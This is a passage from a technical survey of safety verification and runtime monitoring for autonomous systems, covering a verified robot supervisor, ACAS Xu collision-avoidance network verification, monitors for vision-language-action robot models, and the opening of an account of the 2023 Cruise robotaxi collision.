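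A frozen computer could disable both systems at once. Even if only the agent crashes, the interceptor receives no stop signal and keeps forwarding commands. The Dafny proofs confirm this behaviour, because they guarantee that commands pass through unchanged when no stop is in force, and that no stop is in force at the start. The robot can therefore drive before the agent has connected.

The designers could reverse this rule. The agent would send regular messages confirming that the way is clear, and the interceptor would stop the robot if the messages ceased. If the agent crashed or its connection broke, the robot would then stop unnecessarily instead of continuing unsupervised.

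For a final system, Benjumea and colleagues recommend separate computers or processors and redundant sensors. They also note that they did not verify the ROS middleware and that neither the operating system nor the container software is certified for functional safety. A certified operating system would help but would add complexity. Another option is to run a verified safety program on its own processor without an operating system.

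### When a stopped robot is still a hazard

Benjumea and colleagues stress that a stopped robot may still be unsafe, especially near a hazardous location. The interceptor could make recovery harder because it blocks every movement during a stop, including reversing. A robot stopped 4 centimetres from a wall would be stuck there because it could not back away. This design would fail SMOF's default requirement because the robot could not return to its earlier states. Someone might have to enter the room to fetch the robot, although one purpose of using it is to reduce people's exposure to radiation.

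*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists further assumptions on which the mission depends: a detailed map of the inspection points, a charging station outside the room and stable radiation levels after the robot enters. Taylor and Benjumea think a complete map of the surroundings is unlikely to be available in advance. Benjumea and colleagues call for a full safety argument that defines the safe states, the recovery procedures and the response to faults. Nuclear site operators or regulators would also have to accept the verification tools.

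### The case for a small verified supervisor

Benjumea and colleagues still think the pattern is useful. Their method cannot fully verify the navigation software, because that software relies on probabilities and variable sensor data, but a small program with explicit rules is much easier to check. Nuclear inspection suits this approach because the work is tightly constrained and engineers can state many of the hazards in advance. The researchers also documented how the requirement led to the code and tests, which would help an assessor find gaps like the ones above. They expect the pattern to work in mining, aerospace and other fields where a separate program can override the robot's commands.

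The paper says that the guarantees apply mainly to the agent's internal decisions and do not account for perception errors, message delays or uncertainty in the motors. At one point it also states that supervision by a verified, independent agent ensures that critical safety properties are "always preserved", which is a broader claim than its own discussion supports.

They also concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job. They chose an agent because they want the safety system to do more later, such as guide the robot back to a door using stored waypoints. The agent would then have to choose between stopping and retreating when an obstacle blocks the way out, and AJPF is good at finding mistakes in such priorities. But to follow waypoints, the robot must know its position, which in the prototype comes from the unverified navigation system.

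## ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks verified alone and in closed loop

ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, relies on a table of 600 million numbers, whereas the Safe-ROS agent decides by a single rule that a person can read. For an early prototype, researchers compressed the table into neural networks, functions whose thousands of numerical weights come from training. These networks became a standard test for verification tools, which proved many statements about individual outputs. A later study of whole encounters found flights in which following the networks' advice ended in a near collision.

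### From one table to 45 networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the ACAS Xu table is too large for certified aircraft computers. It holds a score for each possible advisory in 120 million situations and takes up more than 2 gigabytes. A network trained to approximate it takes up 2.4 megabytes.

Once a second, the system takes seven inputs:

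- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder;
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's heading;
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's;
- the drone's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn), weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second.

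A single large network took 50 times as long to run as looking up the table. Julian and his co-authors therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five inputs. In ten million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the networks had a near-collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table.

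### Checking a two-unit network by hand

These networks consist of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. To verify a network, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a property of the output, and the verifier searches the region for an input whose output violates the property.

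Suppose a network with two ReLU units chose the gauge robot's speed, in metres per second, from the distance d to an obstacle, in metres:

h₁ = ReLU(d − 0.4)

h₂ = ReLU(d − 1.4)

speed = h₁ − h₂

The verifier must prove that the speed never exceeds 1 when d is between 0 and 2. It can start quickly by bounding each unit separately. Over this range, h₁ lies between 0 and 1.6 and h₂ between 0 and 0.6, so the speed is at most 1.6. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which never occur at the same distance. The verifier therefore splits the problem according to whether each unit is active (passing on its sum) or inactive (outputting zero).

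| h₁ | h₂ | Distances | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 to 0.4 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 0.4 to 1.4 | d − 0.4, so at most 1 |
| Active | Active | 1.4 to 2 | (d − 0.4) − (d − 1.4) = 1 |
| Inactive | Active | None | Impossible |

Within each row the network is a linear formula, so a standard algorithm for linear constraints can search for a speed above 1. None exists, which proves the property. If the limit had been 0.9, the second row would have given a counterexample, such as d = 1.35, where the speed is 0.95.

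Each extra unit can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

### The Reluplex study of 2017

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these cases by extending the simplex method, a long-established algorithm for linear constraints. It lets a unit's output temporarily differ from the value its input requires, then repairs the mismatch, and splits the unit into two cases only after five repairs. Often only about a tenth of the units had to be split.

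They checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on nearly all of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
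| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 |
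| Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| Intruder far away after a strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The violations had different causes. The 35 networks that broke the second property tend to repeat the previous advisory. The researchers later judged this acceptable, so the specification was at fault. The violation after a weak left advisory confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to fix it by retraining.

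Newer tools are much faster than Reluplex, whose completed checks took about ten days of computing in total. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The best-performing tools in the competition calculate bounds that account for how units depend on each other, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and run much of the work on graphics processors.

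The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also settled all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, whereas an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. But those problems concern changes to the pixels of particular images. The tool settled only 125 of 200 deliberately difficult problems for two small vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest's seventh edition.

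### A correct answer that comes too late

The third property in the table, about an approaching intruder, covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so they approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or faster and meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways. The usual definition of a near mid-air collision includes any horizontal separation below 500 feet at the same altitude, so if the aircraft are level with each other, every encounter in this region ends in a near collision, whatever the network advises. The network is right to advise a turn, but proving that it does so doesn't show whether an earlier turn would have kept the aircraft apart.

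The gauge robot's network has the same weakness. It never commands more than 1 metre per second, and it commands a stop 40 centimetres from an obstacle. But if the robot receives a new command only every two seconds, the network can command 1 metre per second when the robot is 1.4 metres from an obstacle, and the robot will hit the obstacle before the next command.

A property of a single network output is an open-loop property. During a flight, each advisory changes the drone's position and heading, which changes the next inputs. The advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. A closed-loop analysis therefore has to follow the whole sequence. Katz and colleagues recognised this and suggested combining their method with hybrid-system proofs, like those for the ground robot, to check that following the advisories avoids collisions.

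### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop system safe for every starting position and every speed in its operating range. They began with the collisions and worked backwards:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation is changing. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
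2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each one. Keep only the states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is inactive. A path that reaches that distance is a complete encounter ending in a near collision.
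5. Replay the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft stay apart, make the grid finer and search again.

Rounding limits the networks to a finite number of possible inputs. The method runs them on each input it needs, so it works for a network of any size or type.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the near collision also occurred without rounding. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail.

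| Drone (ft/s) | Intruder (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the slow drone could not get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The system turned the drone back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept advising right turns, and the aircraft came within 500 feet |
| 111 | 390 | The system switched from a weak left to a strong right shortly before the near collision |

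In the second and most troubling case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already clear of its path. The positions and speeds in Bak and Tran's trace show that the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the drone had flown straight. Instead, the system advised a series of right turns that brought them within 254 feet. None of the ten properties in the Reluplex study covers any moment of this encounter.

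In the fourth case, the intruder's direction crossed the line directly behind the drone, where the measured angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the change of advice.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes when they restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof does not cover the original networks, although a manufacturer could install the rounding step in the aircraft. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so the proof does not exclude a near collision between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend it to continuous time.

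### What the assumptions do to proofs and counterexamples

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and a drone that also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. The counterexamples are stronger because the system fails even under these favourable conditions. However, the assumptions weaken the safety proof, which does not cover the intruder turning or the drone responding late, as may happen in a real flight.

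The networks were an early prototype, and the study does not show that the original table or a later design would fail in the same encounters. Some of the failures may be fixable. Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range or adding a "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" leaves the drone free to manoeuvre.

The speeds also matter for risk. An intruder at 1,100 feet per second travels at about 750 miles per hour, while the drone in the second case flies at 78. When Bak and Tran sampled the whole operating range at random, 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude produced an average of 17 near collisions. Such encounters could be rare enough that the system still reduces the total number of collisions, which is how designers usually judge it. But a system that reduces the total can still cause some collisions, and random testing is poor at finding some of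 these cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, no near collision involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 390.

The study's backward search is itself a formal method, so its results don't show that formal verification failed. To analyze flights rather than the individual outputs covered by earlier proofs, Bak and Tran needed a model of how both aircraft move. Safety engineers must establish whether that model is close enough to real traffic. Researchers had already completed a closed-loop proof for a simpler relative of ACAS Xu. That proof allowed for sensor error and pilot delay, but only with both aircraft at fixed speeds.

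### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most network verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact real arithmetic, but computers round results to limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In one common number format, with rounding downwards, a computer gets 0 if it works from left to right, because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, but 1 if it subtracts first. Different processors may add the terms of a network's weighted sums in different orders, so the network's scores can differ slightly between them. If two advisories have almost equal scores, the drone could receive a different advisory from the one in the proof.

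Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex regularly measured its accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that an attacker can construct inputs or networks for which such errors make a verifier's answer wrong. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

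Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. One benchmark in that competition contained 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample, yet one tool reported 12 of the properties as proved and another reported 18. On ACAS Xu, agreement among three separately developed tools makes such a mistake less likely.

Bak and Tran largely avoid the rounding problem inside the networks because they run the networks instead of reasoning about their arithmetic. An engineer could repeat those runs on the drone's own computer. In the encounters Bak and Tran found, rounding error matters little compared with dozens of consecutive turns in the wrong direction.

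### Closed-loop tools in 2026

Most current tools work forwards from a set of possible states. At each step, they calculate a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach next. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact set is generally intractable, so the tools compute a larger one. If the larger sets contain no collision, the system is safe for that number of steps, but a collision in one of them may be a false alarm because the system may never reach that state.

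A crude method can quickly produce a false alarm for the gauge robot's network. Suppose the robot starts 1.3 to 1.4 metres from an obstacle, receives a command every half second and changes speed instantly. Each step halves its remaining distance to the 40-centimetre mark, so after six steps the robot is 41 to 42 centimetres from the obstacle. A crude tool stores the range of distances and the range of speeds separately, so it loses the link between lower speeds and shorter distances. After one step its range of distances is 0.8 to 0.95 metres, three times as wide as the true range. After six steps the range includes a collision, although the robot never comes closer than 40 centimetres.

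Better tools track the relations between variables. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes a choice between analysing one step at a time and many steps together in a single large calculation. Researchers are still studying how each approach balances precision against the amount of computation required.

The systems these tools handle are still small. In one test from *Closing the Loop* (2026), a car controlled by a network with five layers of 20 units must keep a safe distance when the vehicle ahead brakes sharply. Another test has four state variables and a network with three layers of 100 units. The system must stay within set limits for 20 one-second steps, starting from a small range of states. Both tests replace continuous motion with fixed time steps, so a proof covers only this approximation unless someone also bounds its error.

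Some tools can prove that a system stays safe indefinitely by checking a certificate, a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. The 2025 competition included 12 such problems for control tasks with two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. The networks in these problems had at most about 4,000 parameters, far fewer than the learned policies that now control robots from camera images.

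## Robots run by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces a robot's movements. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, has about 7 billion parameters, more than 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The same network handles perception, decision-making and control, so engineers have no separate decision-making component to verify. Researchers therefore mostly test these models and monitor them while they run.

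### From camera image to movement

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts that these models share:

1. A visual encoder divides each camera image into patches and converts every patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A language model combines the embeddings with the words of the instruction and, in some systems, the positions of the robot's joints.
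3. An action decoder converts the result into commands, such as a change in the gripper's position.

Some decoders pick each value from a fixed list, as a language model picks words. Others calculate continuous values directly, or start from random numbers and adjust them in a few steps until they form a movement.

Developers first train the encoder and the language model on images and text from the internet. They then train the model to reproduce recorded demonstrations of robots doing tasks. This training rewards similarity to the demonstrations, and nobody has to state a rule such as G (person → ¬moving).

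Many models produce an action chunk, a series of movements based on one image. In one setup, π0.5 outputs 50 movements at a time, and the robot carries out ten of them before the model receives a new image. Those ten movements take a second, so a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres between images.

### Why exhaustive verification does not scale

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) reports that existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than vision-language-action models. Faster verifiers would not solve the whole problem, because the inputs are images. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation by giving a range for each. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and nobody knows how to specify which combinations show a person in a corridor. A verifier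 can check how a network responds to small changes in one image, but those changes do not cover a different person in different light.

Open-ended instructions also lack an agreed specification. In *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a language model labelled 87 new kitchen instructions as feasible, infeasible or hazardous, and human reviewers agreed with 74 of the labels. Most of the disagreements were about whether "put X in Y" can mean "put X on Y" when Y is not a container. An engineer would have to settle such questions before writing a formula.

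Testing can find failures without a complete specification, but Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification, the search for a counterexample, gives no guarantee if it finds none. Darwish and colleagues tested OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5 in a simulated kitchen. All four models completed the ten standard tasks they had been trained for. When the researchers reworded each task in 13 ways, success rates ranged from 48 per cent for OpenVLA to 92 per cent for π0.5.

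The 87 new instructions combined familiar actions and objects in new ways. Of these, 24 were feasible, and none of the models completed any of them. OpenVLA performed or attempted one of its trained tasks in 43 of the 87 episodes, and in 13 it created an unrequested hazard, such as a lit stove left unattended. The models had been fine-tuned on this benchmark and the new instructions used a single scene, so the result may not apply to models with broader training. It does show that success on a benchmark can be very weak evidence of how a model will handle a slightly different request.

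### Monitors with explicit rules

One kind of monitor checks rules that people have written. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, wrote temporal-logic rules for 200 simulated household tasks and scored safety separately from success. In one group of tasks, the robot must close a jar before lifting it, which could be written as

¬lifted W closed

W ("weak until") works like U, except that the second condition never has to come true. With U, a robot that never touched the jar would break the rule. At each step, the simulator's record of positions and contacts determines whether "lifted" and "closed" are true, and an automaton updates its verdict. If the robot lifts an open jar, the verdict becomes "violation" and remains so. The monitor doesn't interrupt the run, so the robot can still complete the task and count as both successful and unsafe.

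Models fine-tuned for these tasks broke a rule in 6 to 21 per cent of their successful runs. Models without this fine-tuning appeared safe in 78 to 83 per cent of runs, but often because they never touched the objects. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 touched them in 41 per cent of runs and broke a rule in 54 per cent of those. After fine-tuning, it touched them in 84 per cent of runs and broke a rule in 21 per cent of those. Another model, SmolVLA, also broke a rule in a smaller share of the runs in which it touched objects, but its overall violation rate rose from 17 to 37 per cent because it acted more often.

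Including the safety rule in the instruction did not reliably make runs safer. Among runs in which the robot touched something, adding the rule raised π0.5's share of safe runs from 61 to 74 per cent on the jar tasks but lowered it from 70 to 62 per cent on stacking tasks.

The monitor's verdicts are exact in simulation because it reads the simulator's state. On a physical arm, Peng and colleagues had a human operator judge safety instead. Across 12 matched comparisons, success rates in simulation and on the arm were closely correlated (0.91), but violation rates were not (0.09). The scenes matched only approximately, and each comparison had just 30 runs in simulation and 30 on the arm. Even so, a developer should not use the simulated violation rate to predict how often the real arm will break a rule.

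Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, turn written laboratory rules into guards that can block an action. One rule says not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, because the mixture releases chlorine gas. The system handles it as follows:

1. A fine-tuned language model converts the sentence into a structured record. It lists the type of rule, the two substances, the actions concerned (pour, transfer and mix), the condition to check, the severity and the response.
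2. A compiler uses the record to build a monitor from a library of checks.
3. The robot's controller proposes to pour acid into a beaker.
4. The monitor looks up the beaker's contents, finds sodium hypochlorite and blocks the action.

Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent, with 6.2 per cent false interventions. According to their results table, the 39.5 per cent figure comes from monitors built by the same language model before fine-tuning. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of better translation, not the benefit of having a guard.

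In a separate replay of 100 scenarios, the guards caught 41 of the 70 unsafe ones and raised false alarms in 7 of the 30 safe ones. Monitors built from human-checked records still missed 16 unsafe scenarios, because the library had no check for hazards such as reactions that give off heat. All the tests were run in simulation, with a smaller learned controller instead of a vision-language-action model. The simulator also supplied data on what each container held, which a real laboratory would have to track.

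### Monitors that learn what normal execution looks like

A learned monitor compares the current run with earlier successful ones and needs no rule for each hazard. Darwish and colleagues' monitor uses the model's attention, a measure of how much each part of the image influences the next movement:

1. Each time the model chooses a movement, the monitor calculates a map of its attention.
2. It adds up the attention on each object and sorts the totals into four groups: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects and the gripper.
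3. It compares the sequence so far with one from a successful run, stretching time where necessary so that a slow run can still match.
4. It calculates two scores, one for straying from the successful sequence and one for failing to complete it.
5. If either score stays above its threshold for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot. It ignores the first two seconds.

In one failed run, the model's attention moved to a plate when it should have been on a bowl and a drawer. The score was too high in every second after the first, and the monitor issued its verdict at five seconds, the earliest time the rule allows.

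| Model | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median time to stop a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

These figures come from recordings of simulated 20-second runs of the reworded tasks. The monitor missed up to 13 per cent of failures and wrongly stopped 3 to 5 per cent of runs that would have succeeded. It caught all 11 of π0.5's failures, but 11 is too few to rule out a true miss rate of more than 20 per cent. False stops also matter more for a good model. Five of the 16 stops for π0.5 were false, compared with 3 of 61 for OpenVLA.

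In most of the failures the monitor did not detect, the model attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. The monitor also needs a successful run for comparison. It had none for the 87 new instructions, so it rejected them all.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal. It fits a linear formula to π0.5's internal activations to estimate how much of the task remains. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the formula estimates that 70 per cent remains, the robot is far behind and the monitor raises an alarm. The calculation takes 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 milliseconds for a separate 4-billion-parameter model that also estimates progress.

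In simulation, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, this monitor had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19 per cent halfway through and 64 per cent by the end. On a real arm, it did worse than chance at recognising failures in a task that required pouring coffee beans without spilling any. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that a small spill barely changes the activations. But versions of the monitor trained only on other tasks did well on the pouring task. Each task had just 20 runs, so neither result is secure.

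### What a conformal guarantee promises

Darwish and colleagues set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past scores to limit future errors. OpenVLA had 63 successful runs, each with a score for how far it strayed from normal. For a target of at most 5 per cent false stops, the threshold is the 61st smallest score. If the next successful run is exchangeable with the other 63, meaning that the 64 runs were equally likely to occur in any order, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 64. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 62nd, 63rd or 64th, so the chance of a false stop is at most 3/64, or 4.7 per cent.

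The method does not assume any particular distribution of scores, but it does assume exchangeability, which is a strong assumption for a robot. If the owner moves the robot to a kitchen with different lighting, the old runs no longer represent the new ones. The limit also applies only on average, so a monitor could meet it while stopping 1 per cent of successful runs in daylight and 15 per cent in the evening, if most runs took place in daylight. Because the calculation uses only successful runs, it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

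Darwish and colleagues don't claim this guarantee for their monitor. They used the same runs to estimate normal behaviour and to set the threshold, which violates the conditions of the simple proof, so they call 5 per cent a nominal target. A version that used separate runs for each step qualifies for the guarantee, but it caught 76 per cent of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, compared with 87 per cent for the original monitor.

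### Temporal logic over learned representations

An explicit rule needs true-or-false propositions such as "grasped", which on a real robot have to be obtained from images. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define each proposition by example. An engineer supplies reference images of, say, an object that the gripper is not holding. An encoder converts these and the current camera image into embeddings, and "not_grasped" is true if the current embedding is close enough to one of the reference embeddings. Rules can then combine these propositions using ordinary temporal operators.

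In their example, the rule is G not_grasped and the threshold is 0.409. The distances over four consecutive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three are below the threshold and satisfy not_grasped. The fourth is above it, so the monitor reports a violation when the gripper takes hold.

Conformal prediction can also set the threshold, this time to limit missed detections. In a simple navigation test, this raised the share of true events detected from 83 to 93 per cent but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87 to 79 per cent. On recordings from real robots, the monitor identified the correct order of events in four of five episodes. It failed in the other, where the encoder produced similar representations for different stages of the task.

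The operators G and F keep their exact meaning in this logic, but "not_grasped" now means that an image resembles certain other images. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret such propositions. An engineer can calculate whether the formula holds, but needs labelled examples to measure how often the proposition matches reality.

### Time to diagnose and time to react

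A monitor that waits for more evidence makes fewer mistakes but leaves less time to act. Darwish and colleagues' three-second rule avoids stopping a robot that briefly goes off course and recovers, but a cup can fall off a table in less than half a second. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared alarm times with the start of each failure. One widely used learned detector raised its alarm late in three of four settings, with an average delay of 27 per cent of the run in one of them.

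Checking an action before the robot performs it avoids some of this delay. *Pre-VLA* (2026) describes a check that takes 184 milliseconds per action chunk, which would add about 18 per cent to a one-second chunk if the robot had to wait for it. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) combine a prediction of a proposed action's consequences with a check of the current image.

A prompt alarm is useful only if the robot can respond effectively. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated runs at many points, then restarted from each point and tried different responses. In 14 of the 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures they examined, there was at least one saved point from which the robot had an estimated chance of success of at least one half if it carried on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, releases any object and backs away, raised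 this to 34. In the other 32, neither response reached that threshold from any saved point, so better timing alone would not have helped.

The remaining option is to stop and start again, so each false alarm wastes time. Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks and fails 10. Stopping each failure early saves 20 seconds, or 200 seconds in all. If each false alarm adds 60 seconds for a reset and another attempt, four false alarms among the other 90 tasks lose more time than early stopping saves. Using their own figures, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even a detector that caught every failure would be worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0 to 3.3 per cent.

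Their calculation counts time but not damage. If an alarm prevented one of the ten failures in the example from breaking equipment that takes an hour to replace, the monitor could raise 63 false alarms and still be worthwhile. The acceptable false-alarm rate therefore depends on the severity of each failure, which a detection score does not measure but a hazard analysis can estimate.

### Whether monitors inherit the perception problem

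The best argument for monitoring is that it requires much less of engineers than verification does. Because a monitor checks only the current run, engineers don't have to describe every possible image. An explicit rule is short enough for a person to inspect, and it can stay in place when developers replace the model. Until verifiers can handle networks of this size, monitoring is also one of the few ways to catch failures that testing missed.

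The main objection to monitors is that they must also perceive the world. If a model mistakes bleach for water, a monitor that relies on the same image may make the same mistake. The learned monitors described above are especially vulnerable to this because they depend on the model's attention or activations.

Corsi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving the final decision to a small network with its own sensors. The large model interprets the images and the instruction, then passes on a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, with two layers of 32 units, combines this list with readings such as 11 distances from a laser scanner and selects the action. A verifier searches for ranges of sensor readings in which no list can lead to an unsafe action. Within those ranges, the robot avoids an obstacle even if the large model has failed to recognise it.

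The guarantee is probabilistic because the verifier works partly by sampling. Outside the verified ranges, a separate program checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The researchers found no safety violations when they tested the combined system in three simulated settings, and they also ran it on a physical robot. However, the system protects only against what the sensors can measure. If the 11 laser beams are evenly spaced over 180 degrees, neighbouring beams are 31 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, and a person's leg could fit between them.

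*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a monitor that compares camera images with the movements measured by sensors in the robot's joints. If the arm is moving but the picture stays the same, the image is probably out of date. In simulation, the monitor brought the robot to a safe stop in every trial with frozen images. It would not detect that a robot had misinterpreted a clear, current image, as in the mistake about the bleach.

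The objection is therefore weaker for rules about distance, force or movement, which separate sensors can measure, than for rules about what an object is. The guard could also check some rules about objects without image recognition. For example, laboratory staff could scan a barcode whenever they fill a container, though the guard would then depend on them scanning every one.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models control of simulated robots, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot, through interfaces ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a benchmark in which such models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks.

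Companies usually offer their strongest models only as an online service, without access to the internal activations that a progress probe needs. An explicit monitor can still check the model's commands, and this is easier when the commands are abstract. For example, Paltrinieri and Ferrando have a rule against opening the gripper while driving. A monitor can apply it directly to a request to open the gripper, but would first have to interpret the data if it received a stream of motor currents.

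## The Cruise driverless-car collision of October 2023

Most of the monitors described so far respond to trouble by stopping the robot. On 2 October 2023 an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, because it was performing a manoeuvre that Cruise's engineers had designed to reduce danger after a crash.

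In January 2024, Cruise published two reports it had commissioned (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Neither report assessed Cruise's wider safety practices. Koopman (2024) combines the two timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and draws safety lessons from them. He recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

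### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light, to the right of a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time (s) | Event | Speed of Cruise car (mph) |
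|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She moves into the Nissan's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 15.0 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
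| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car sets off to pull over | Up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel-speed discrepancy and begins a stop | Not given |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, with her underneath | 0 |

The speeds and distances before the impact are consistent. Exponent puts the car 21.5 feet from the point of impact 0.78 seconds beforehand, and a car travelling at 18.4 mph and speeding up slightly would cover that distance in that time.

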